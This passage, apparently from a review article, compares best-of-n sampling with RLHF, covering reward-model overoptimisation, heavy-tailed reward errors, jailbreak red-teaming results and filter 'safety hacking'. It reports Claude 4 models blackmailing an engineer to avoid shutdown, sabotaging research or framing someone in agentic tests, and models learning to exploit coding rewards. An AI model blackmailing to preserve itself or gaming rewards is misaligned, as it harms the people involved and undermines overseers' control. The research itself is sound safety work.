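Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with this ideal form of RLHF in their study of reward model data. They reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the exponential factor and measured the true reward with their gold model. The peak true reward grew with the amount of data in the same way for both methods, and the same formula fitted both about equally well. They did not train a network to reach the reweighted distribution and left that test to future work. Their samples would also usually miss any faulty answer that occurs much less often than once in 8,192 samples.

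Shlegeris wrote that whether best-of-n sampling or RLHF does more damage at a given score depends on how the scores and true values of answers are jointly distributed, so there is no general reason to expect RLHF to be worse.

### Why a trained network may miss the optimum

Korbak and colleagues' proof describes the best distribution over answers, but a network may be unable to represent it. In Marks's three-component generator, for example, no choice of weights reproduces the reweighted distribution. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from a faulty reward, because a developer can specify the right target and still train a model that misses it. Real networks are far more flexible than Marks's generator, but they also have to generalise from the tiny share of possible answers that training scores.

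The training code can also aim at something else. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) tested common ways of estimating how the KL penalty should change the weights. Two of them failed to bring the model closer to the optimum. One of these two converges to a different distribution,

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This factor still depends only on the score, so a network that reached this distribution would preserve the relation between score and truth. Missing the optimum is therefore not enough to break the correlation. The model also has to change the odds between answers with equal scores.

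Many training runs end far from the optimum because they use a weak penalty or stop early. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning experiments. When they added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher true score, so the penalty affected true quality about as much as stopping sooner did. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. A model whose training stops partway may not match the exponential formula for any β. Christiano wrote that without a penalty the comparison depends on the details of gradient descent. He thought the two methods seemed quite similar in practice and was unsure which would be worse.

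For AI agents that use tools, the formula can describe a result that no training could achieve. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has only one possible action and then succeeds or fails on a fair coin flip. Applying the exponential factor to whole runs, with β = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, would raise the success rate from 50% to 73%, but training cannot change the coin's odds. Selecting among completed runs can still improve the result, because with best-of-4 at least one run succeeds 94% of the time. Selection has this advantage only when the failed runs leave no lasting effects, as in a simulation. If each run sends real emails or spends real money, choosing the best one does not undo the others.

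### One enormous error

Even a network that reaches the optimum can be much less safe than best-of-n, because the exponential factor depends on the size of the scores. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower limit on how often the KL-penalised optimum uses the strategy with the highest reward. If the original model uses that strategy 5% of the time, its reward is at least 1 higher than any other strategy's, and β is 0.1, the optimum uses it at least 99.9% of the time. Best-of-16 would use it 56% of the time. Using the strategy more often helps if it is good but does harm if the reward model overrates it.

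LawrenceC, another commenter under Shlegeris's post, gave an extreme example in which a model is equally likely to produce any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, or one faulty sentence whose reward is mistakenly 100,000. The table compares selection with the KL-penalised optimum.

| Method | Chance of the faulty sentence | Average reward when the sentence is ordinary |
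|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Best-of-100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |
| KL-penalised, β = 1 | practically certain | 99 |
| KL-penalised, β = 7,200 | about 1 in 2 | 50.1 |
| KL-penalised, β = 21,700 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.04 |
| KL-penalised, β = 1, rewards capped at 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |

Best-of-100 returns the faulty sentence only if it is among the 100 samples. No value of β makes the KL-penalised optimum both useful and safe. It returns the faulty sentence most of the time unless β exceeds about 7,200, and at that strength the reward barely affects ordinary sentences. One with a reward of 100 is only 1.4% more probable than one with a reward of 0.

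The last row shows that the size of the error causes the failure. Once a developer caps rewards at 100, the trained model does as well as best-of-100, and LawrenceC noted that his example assumes no cap. Training on each answer's rank instead of its raw score would also work. Best-of-n has this protection automatically, which matters when nobody knows that the fault exists. But the protection weakens as n grows, and best-of-1,000,000 would return the faulty sentence 63% of the time.

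*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. A model can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the original, while its answers are no better. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above a million then occur once in $10^{18}$ answers. If training raises this rate to once in 100,000, the average score rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all answers are the same as before, so users would see no improvement, and a developer who checked a few thousand answers would probably not find any of those that raised the average.

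Their results do not favour selection in general, because the shape of the error distribution matters more than the choice between selecting and training. When a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, raising the threshold can eventually stop helping. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, the expected quality of the kept answers falls back to its original level as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, harder optimisation keeps improving true quality under either method.

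Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. Errors as large as LawrenceC's therefore seem unlikely with current reward models of this kind, but they are more plausible when the reward is a real-world outcome such as an agent's profit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post presenting the same theory, suggests two safeguards, which are keeping rewards within fixed limits or capping how far training can raise the odds of any action. Best-of-n already comes close to imposing such a cap.

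However, small errors can be enough to mislead training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model that usually gives good answers, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally gives bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good answers correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose bad answers make up 0.1% of the output, the judge scores them 1, and β is 0.1. The KL-penalised optimum then gives a bad answer about 96% of the time. The judge's average squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.004, so it would look accurate in a routine test. Best-of-16 would return a bad answer 1.6% of the time, but best-of-n with about 3,100 samples would return bad answers as often as the trained model. This is because, with only two possible scores, reweighting methods that reach the same average score return the same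 mixture of answers.

### Is selection safer only because it is weaker?

Jenner himself raised this objection, writing that selection may seem safer because people almost never filter strongly enough to get answers that raters like as much as a fine-tuned model's. LawrenceC wrote that reinforcement learning routinely finds texts 30 nats or more away from the original model, and that selection would need about $e^{30}$, or $10^{13}$, samples to go that far. With the 8-billion-parameter models and 500-token answers from the earlier cost example, a single query would then take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 200,000 times as many as that example's summarisation training run. LawrenceC added that best-of-$10^{13}$ would not clearly be safe either.

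The 30 nats probably overstate how much harder RLHF optimizes for the reward. If a trained model begins every answer with a polite phrase that the original model would use once in 22,000 answers, that phrase alone accounts for 10 nats, even if it barely affects the score. It is fairer to compare the two methods at equal scores.

Selection may even be worse than training when both reach the same score. Rohin Shah pointed out that training can change how a model produces answers, whereas selection can reach a high score only by sampling more and more extreme outputs from the original model. He therefore expected selection to suffer more from reward models that work on typical answers but fail on unusual ones. Davidad expected this problem to be small because some of the answers that people rate highest should also be among the most useful. Jenner replied that people may be most confident about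 simple answers, and that the simplest convincing answer may be false. In that case, the highest-rated answers could be bad, and both methods would find them.

A follow-up post, *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, proposes training without maximising the score. Developers attach human ratings to texts, train a model to continue texts with a given rating, then request a high rating that people still regularly achieve. According to the post, this should exploit raters less than RLHF does, but more as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Much of the safety would then come from requesting a less extreme rating, and developers can also aim for a lower score with RLHF by stopping training sooner.

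### Comparing the methods at equal usefulness

A developer usually needs answers of a certain quality, so the two methods should be compared at that quality. If a few dozen samples are enough to reach it, best-of-n can match the trained model while still limiting how often rare answers appear. In LawrenceC's example, best-of-100 and the model trained to the optimum with β = 1 have the same average reward on ordinary sentences, but only the trained model almost always returns the faulty sentence. Best-of-n is safer in this case unless the developer also caps the rewards.

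The limit gives little protection if reaching the required quality takes thousands of samples. With n = 10,000, a dangerous answer that the original model gives once in a million draws could reach one user in 100. If good answers are too rare to find with any practical n, the safety of selection doesn't help, and the developer has to train the model or find a better generator.

Shlegeris argued that RLHF is probably safer than careful prompting because it gets more useful work out of a model, so a developer can reach a given level of performance with a less capable one. The same reasoning could count against best-of-n on tasks where it improves performance less than training does, since the developer might need a more capable generator to make up the difference. How much this matters depends on whether the extra capability makes the model more dangerous, for instance by making it better at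 deceiving its overseers. Davidad restated Shlegeris's argument in its strongest form and found the logic valid but several premises doubtful.

### What would settle the question

The participants agreed on more than the exchange might suggest. Shlegeris accepted davidad's first two steps, that human feedback is systematically wrong and that the original model contains useful correlations. Davidad felt slightly better about RLHF after learning that InstructGPT's training penalized moving away from the original model, though he still thought a practical penalty would only trade some helpfulness for some protection. He was not very optimistic about filtering as a complete solution either. Jenner became much less sure of his position when he learned of the Bayesian result. That left the empirical question of whether training changes the odds between answers with equal scores.

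To test this directly, researchers could train a copy of a generator against a reward model and collect answers from both the original and the trained copy. They would group the answers by score and have experts check what share of each group is correct. If, at the same score, 70% of the original model's answers are correct but only 65% of the trained model's are, training has weakened the correlation between score and correctness. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 1,400 checked answers from each version. Getting enough high-scoring answers from the original model would take many samples, so the test works only at scores that best-of-n can reach.

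Gao and colleagues' comparison at equal proxy scores comes close to this test, but it was inconclusive, and its gold model only stood in for an ordinary rater. Davidad worried about the difference between a rater's quick approval and the judgement a whole research group would reach with unlimited time. Measuring that difference requires experts to check slowly for things raters tend to miss, such as invented facts in a convincing explanation.

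The checks also have to cover the answers each method returns. Dandapanthula and colleagues tried to repair a faulty judge before training on it, using tasks that included writing clinical notes. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with labels on the original model's ordinary samples, but decreased when they used labels on samples chosen to cover what the optimised model might produce. Detecting very rare failures would take far more checking than detecting differences in average accuracy. If experts found no dangerous answer among 3,000, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000.

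## How well does it work as a safety measure, and when is it preferred to training?

Selecting among samples makes a language model harder to misuse, but many failures remain. In an early test with human attackers in 2022, selection did at least as well as RLHF. Later work found that when a program filters answers for safety and then picks the best one, a poor ranker can favour unsafe answers that the filter missed. Safety training can fail too, because a model that learns to behave well in one kind of situation may not do so in another. The choice therefore depends on practical conditions, such as who controls the weights, how many queries the system answers and whether it can try an action more than once.

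### The 2022 red-teaming study

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 US crowdworkers to hold conversations with Anthropic's models and try to make them say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size there were four types of model:

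- The plain model was a pretrained language model with one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would reply like a chat assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The selecting model drew 16 answers from the prompted model and ranked them with a reward model.
- The RLHF model started as the prompted model and trained to earn high scores from the same reward model.

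At each turn the attacker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. The selecting model showed the two answers its ranker ranked least harmful, which made it slightly weaker than true best-of-16. If scores follow a normal distribution, the second-best of 16 answers averages 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the best.

Attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The reward model also scored every reply, and the lowest score in a conversation counted as the conversation's result. By the attackers' ratings, the selecting model was the hardest to attack at every size, the 14 sample conversations made no visible difference, and no type of model became clearly harder or easier to attack as it grew. By the reward model's scores, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types stayed about the same. At 52 billion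 parameters, RLHF and selection had equal scores.

The reward model's scores are weaker evidence than the attackers' ratings, because the researchers had also used the reward model to select one model's answers and to train another. The scores may also favour selection because the reward model was trained on attacks against the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, which generated the samples for the selecting model at that size. RLHF had made its model's answers less like those in that training data. The attackers' ratings avoid these problems but are subjective. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement among them and the original attacker was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

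Ganguli and colleagues also observed that the selecting model tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Selection makes this likely even if the generator seldom evades. If the prompted model evades a request in 10% of its samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 samples will be evasive, and a ranker that penalises harm will probably place that sample near the top. The researchers had trained the reward model on judgements of helpfulness as well, partly to discourage this. They did not measure how helpful each model was, so their results can't show which method is safer at equal usefulness.

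Neither best-of-n sampling nor RLHF came close to stopping every attack. Some conversations with each type of model still had very low harmlessness scores. In one, the best-of-n model first responded to a harmful question and became reluctant only as the conversation got worse.

Ganguli and colleagues expected RLHF and best-of-n sampling to behave similarly but not identically. They noted that RLHF takes a lot of compute during training, while best-of-n sampling takes a lot at inference.

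### The cost of defending a model by search

More elaborate searches than best-of-n can use more compute and protect less. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with two kinds of tree search, which extend several partial answers at once and keep the most promising. Llama 3 8B generated the answers, Llama Guard 3 1B scored their safety, and the researchers measured how often a known attack still produced harmful text. With about 90 trillion operations per prompt, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-n, about 70% against beam search and about 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

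Tree search did worse because scoring used up much of its budget, even with a safety model one-eighth the size of the generator. Best-of-n runs the safety model once for each finished answer, whereas a tree search runs it on many partial answers at every step. This part of the study used only a tenth of a prompt collection, so the gap between the two tree searches could be due to chance. The full collection gave the same order, with attacks succeeding 58% of the time against best-of-n, 76% and 79% against the tree searches, and 90% with no defence.

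The researchers' own method, SAFFRON-1, is a tree search with a scorer that needs less computation and rates every possible next token in a single run. It reduced the attack success rate to about 40% with roughly 60 trillion operations, while the best of the other methods needed about 190 trillion. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable default defence, but not the most efficient one.

This kind of defence uses a lot of compute for what it achieves, since half of the attacks still succeeded. The 90 trillion operations are about eight times what an 8-billion-parameter model needs for one 500-token answer to a 200-token prompt, even though the answers in the test had at most 32 tokens.

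### Safety hacking

A developer who wants answers that are both safe and useful can combine a safety filter with a reward model. The program draws n answers, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. If the filter rejects them all, the program declines to answer. The filter misses a few unsafe answers, and Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that if the reward model scores those highly, a larger n makes the program more likely to return one. They call this safety hacking.

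To see how it grows with n, choose any score t. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the chance that it is unsafe but still passes and scores above t. The program is certain to return an unsafe answer whenever at least one unsafe answer of this kind turns up and no safe one does. Therefore

$$P(\text{unsafe answer returned}) \ge (1-a)^n - (1-a-b)^n$$

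The bound is simplest when t is the highest score that any safe answer can reach, so that a is zero. It then becomes 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, the chance of at least one success in n tries. If 1% of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the program returns an unsafe answer at least 15% of the time at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. The bound can remain high even when safe answers sometimes score above t. If a is 0.1% and b is 1%, it is still 57% at n = 100.

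Drawing more samples can make an unsafe answer more likely to be returned, even when unsafe answers don't score highly on average. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of answers were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the ranker's errors were spread five times as widely on the unsafe ones. With one sample, 2.3% of returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, because the highest scores almost always belonged to unsafe answers that the ranker had greatly overrated.

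A good filter increases the number of samples needed for this effect to appear but does not prevent it. If one draw in 10,000 is an unsafe answer that passes the filter, and the ranker always prefers it, best-of-16 returns such an answer 0.16% of the time. The theoretical result is therefore most worrying for systems that use hundreds or thousands of samples, or whose filters let through far more than one unsafe answer per 10,000 draws.

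In an experiment with real models, the filter did miss far more. Wachi and colleagues collected 714 prompts from public tests of harmful requests and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, and one of two reward models ranked them. An answer counted as unsafe if it passed the filter but HarmBench's separate classifier judged it harmful. The table gives the share of returned answers that were unsafe and splits the figure for n = 256 by cause.

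| Ranker | n = 1 | n = 256 | No safe answer passed the filter | An unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver 7B | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both rows, so the ranker alone accounts for the difference. More samples made the system safer with Skywork but less safe with Beaver, even though larger samples more often included a safe answer. As n grew, GPT-5-mini, which rated the answers for both safety and usefulness, also gave lower ratings to the answers Beaver chose, while Beaver's own scores kept rising. When Beaver ranked the answers, a second filter, ShieldGemma 2B, gave the same pattern as Llama Guard, though with a smaller increase.

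Selection had a modest effect compared with the filter's original failure rate. Without any ranking, 9.1% of answers were unsafe, and going from one sample to 256 with the worse ranker added 4.3 percentage points. Some of that 9.1% may be harmless answers that the HarmBench classifier misjudged, since the experiment measures disagreement between two imperfect classifiers. All the prompts were hostile, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

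### What regularisation can and cannot repair

Regularisation here means limiting how far selection may move from the answers that pass the filter. Wachi and colleagues first cut off reward scores at fixed upper and lower limits, then apply the pessimistic algorithm described earlier to the answers that passed. The algorithm caps how much more probable any answer can become, however many samples the program draws.

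A more general result covers any method of choosing among the filtered answers. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, and C the coverage coefficient from the earlier discussion, which is larger when selection concentrates on fewer answers. Then

$$\left|P(\text{unsafe answer returned}) - \kappa\right| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

Regularisation stops a bad ranker from making the system much less safe than it is with the filter alone, but it also stops a good ranker from making it much safer. In the experiment with Skywork, ordinary best-of-256 returned unsafe answers 6.8% of the time and the regularised version 8.7%. Regularisation is mainly useful when the developer doesn't know how the ranker behaves on unsafe answers.

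Regularisation cannot remove the unsafe answers that the filter let through, because the algorithm cannot identify them. If C is 1, the program does not use the reward and returns unsafe answers at the rate κ. Lowering that rate requires a better filter or a generator that produces fewer unsafe answers.

### How far safety training carries over

Training can give a developer such a generator if good behaviour extends to situations outside the training data. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, showed how this can fail. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that AI agents use. When tested as agents in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the gap in training was largely responsible.

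They then tried several training datasets on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took a harmful action in three such tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios similar to the tests, in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more discussion of ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
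| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the training data was very different from the tests. In that data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice in a chat. The model trained on it also had the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

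Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, also carried over. In another experiment, training on these documents and on stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of situations, and that they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

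In one of their failed attempts, they used the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF to choose the training examples, and the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour for agents. Best-of-n with the same reward model would probably have chosen badly among an agent's actions too. Best-of-n avoids retraining the generator, but the reward model still has to score outputs in situations that its own training did not include.

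Reports on safety training are mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about Anthropic's work on the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in simulated multi-turn conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The two accounts are compatible, because the ten problems already had public benchmarks that the agents could use to improve their methods, while a developer shaping a model's whole character has no comparable measure.

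The outcome of safety training can also depend on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical safety fine-tuning adopted different values because they had earlier trained on documents describing different specifications for their behavior. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore be unable to predict the effect from its own data.

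Training on flawed rewards can also teach a model bad behaviour that carries over to other tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined models that had learned to exploit flaws in the rewards for coding tasks. It concludes that this causes some misaligned behaviour, which it measured with three tests of deception. The wider effect was limited, and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of such exploits gave no misaligned answers on the main test of misalignment. An internal feature linked to toxic personas was more active than in a comparable model without the exploits, but less active than in models trained on bad advice. Best-of-n can't cause this spread because the generator isn't trained on the scores, though it can still return an answer that exploits the same flaw.

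### Conditions that favour selection

A company that uses another firm's model through an online service usually can't change the weights, or can do so only in the ways the provider offers. It can still buy several answers to each prompt and rank them with its own model, such as one of the open filters and reward models in Wachi and colleagues' experiment. It pays for every sample and has to retest the ranker whenever the provider updates the generator.

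Selection also suits systems that answer only a few, important queries. A hospital department that asked 50 questions a day would take about 180 years to reach the break-even point calculated earlier for best-of-16. For important questions, a specialist can also read the runners-up and overrule the ranker. The developer should still keep n moderate, because selection can make a rare and dangerous answer up to n times as probable.

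When rules change often, a developer can replace the filter or ranker and see the effect at the next query. In Wachi and colleagues' experiment, changing only the ranker cut the share of unsafe answers at n = 256 from 13.4% to 6.8%. The reverse change would have nearly doubled that share, so each new ranker needs testing on the actual generator before use.

Training can take little computation, which weakens this argument for selection. Chen, Wen and Kirchner allowed their agents about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip for each method. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, that is about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. In the earlier example, best-of-16 would add that much computation in about 2,400 queries. Even if a developer needed 100 attempts to find a good fix, training would use less computation than best-of-16 after about 240,000 queries. But checking that each fix carries over to new situations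 without causing other problems still takes a lot of time, which a developer who changes the rules every week may not have.

Selection is also useful when a developer has a judge that should stay out of training. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, once a model had been trained on test-like scenarios, a low rate of harmful actions in the tests no longer meant that it behaved well in general, so the tests had lost much of their value as a warning. Similarly, if a developer trains a generator until a safety classifier no longer flags its outputs, the generator may have become safer, or it may have learned to produce harms that the classifier misses.

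In best-of-n sampling, the reward model scores n samples per query from a generator that was never trained to satisfy it. The share of all samples that it flags is an ongoing measure of how often the generator goes wrong. But its score for the selected answer is not independent evidence, because that answer was selected for its high score. A developer who wants to check the answers users receive needs a second reward model or human reviewers.

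### Conditions that favour training

Once a developer releases a model's weights, selection is almost impossible to enforce, because anyone who downloads the generator can run it without the ranker. Qiu and colleagues therefore say that their defence applies only to closed models. Safety training affects every copy of the weights, but it can be removed. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for $0.20. For a model with open weights, safety training mainly protects ordinary users, who don't want to remove it.

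Heavy traffic favours training because a busy service soon passes the break-even point. Such a service can limit the cost of best-of-n by drawing several samples only for sensitive requests. In the earlier example, best-of-16 cost 28 times as much as a single answer. If a classifier sent 2% of queries to best-of-16 and the rest received one sample, the average cost would be only 54% higher than with one sample for every query, plus the cost of the classifier. Only the sensitive requests that the classifier recognises would benefit.

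Agents often take actions that nobody can undo, and choosing the best of several completed runs doesn't reverse the effects of the others. A program could instead draw n proposals for the next action and carry out only the best one. The ranker then has to predict consequences rather than judge results, and the risk of a harmful mistake grows with the number of steps. If the ranker lets through a harmful action once in 1,000 steps, a 50-step task will include at least one about 5% of the time. Wachi and colleagues suspect that repeated steering towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more than ordinary best-of-n does, but their results assume n independent complete runs, so they don't cover choosing one action at a time.

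Training is therefore the better foundation for agents, because it makes the first proposal more likely to be acceptable. But it works only if it includes situations like those the agent will face. Kutasov and colleagues improved results by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing chat exercises, even though the tools had no use in those exercises.

Finally, even a perfect ranker can't help if safe answers are too rare to appear among the samples. Where a refusal is acceptable, a filter solves this by rejecting every sample and declining to answer. But if the user needs a real answer, for example about an overdose, and nearly all of the generator's answers contain a dangerous mistake, the developer has to train the model or use a different one.

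### Using both

Many developers meet conditions from both lists. A company may control its own weights and have heavy traffic, but also handle some requests where a mistake would be serious. It can train the generator so that unsafe answers become rare, then filter and rank a moderate number of samples for the high-stakes requests. Fewer unsafe answers then reach the filter, which catches some of those that remain.

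How much training and filtering support each other depends on whether the training used the same filter. The invented example below starts with a generator that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time and a filter that misses 5% of them. The last column assumes the worst possible ranker, which ranks any unsafe answer that passes the filter above every safe one.

| Generator | Unsafe draws | Share of these that pass the filter | Unsafe draws that pass | Unsafe answers from best-of-16, worst case |
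|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 20% | 5% | 1% | 15% |
| Safety training that did not use the filter | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Training to satisfy the filter | 2% | 100% | 2% | 28% |

Both trained generators give an unsafe answer in 2% of draws. In the second row, the filter still catches most of these answers. In the third row, training has removed only the unsafe answers that the filter could recognise and has made some of the others more common, so the filter catches none of those that remain. Real cases would lie between these two. Even training on other data can leave behind the unsafe answers that are hardest to recognise, which would raise the 5% in the second row.

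A developer who uses both fine-tuning and best-of-n sampling should therefore train with one set of judgements and select answers with another. Using a second reward model with different training data and a different base model makes it less likely that both sets miss the same unsafe answers. The developer also needs a third source of judgements, used for neither training nor selection, to measure how often users still receive an unsafe answer.

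Developers of open models can't make anyone run a ranker, but they can still combine the two methods by training the model before release on the answers the ranker scores highest, as Meta did with Llama. Using the ranker this way has the same risks as using any other training reward, and users get whatever safety the weights retain.
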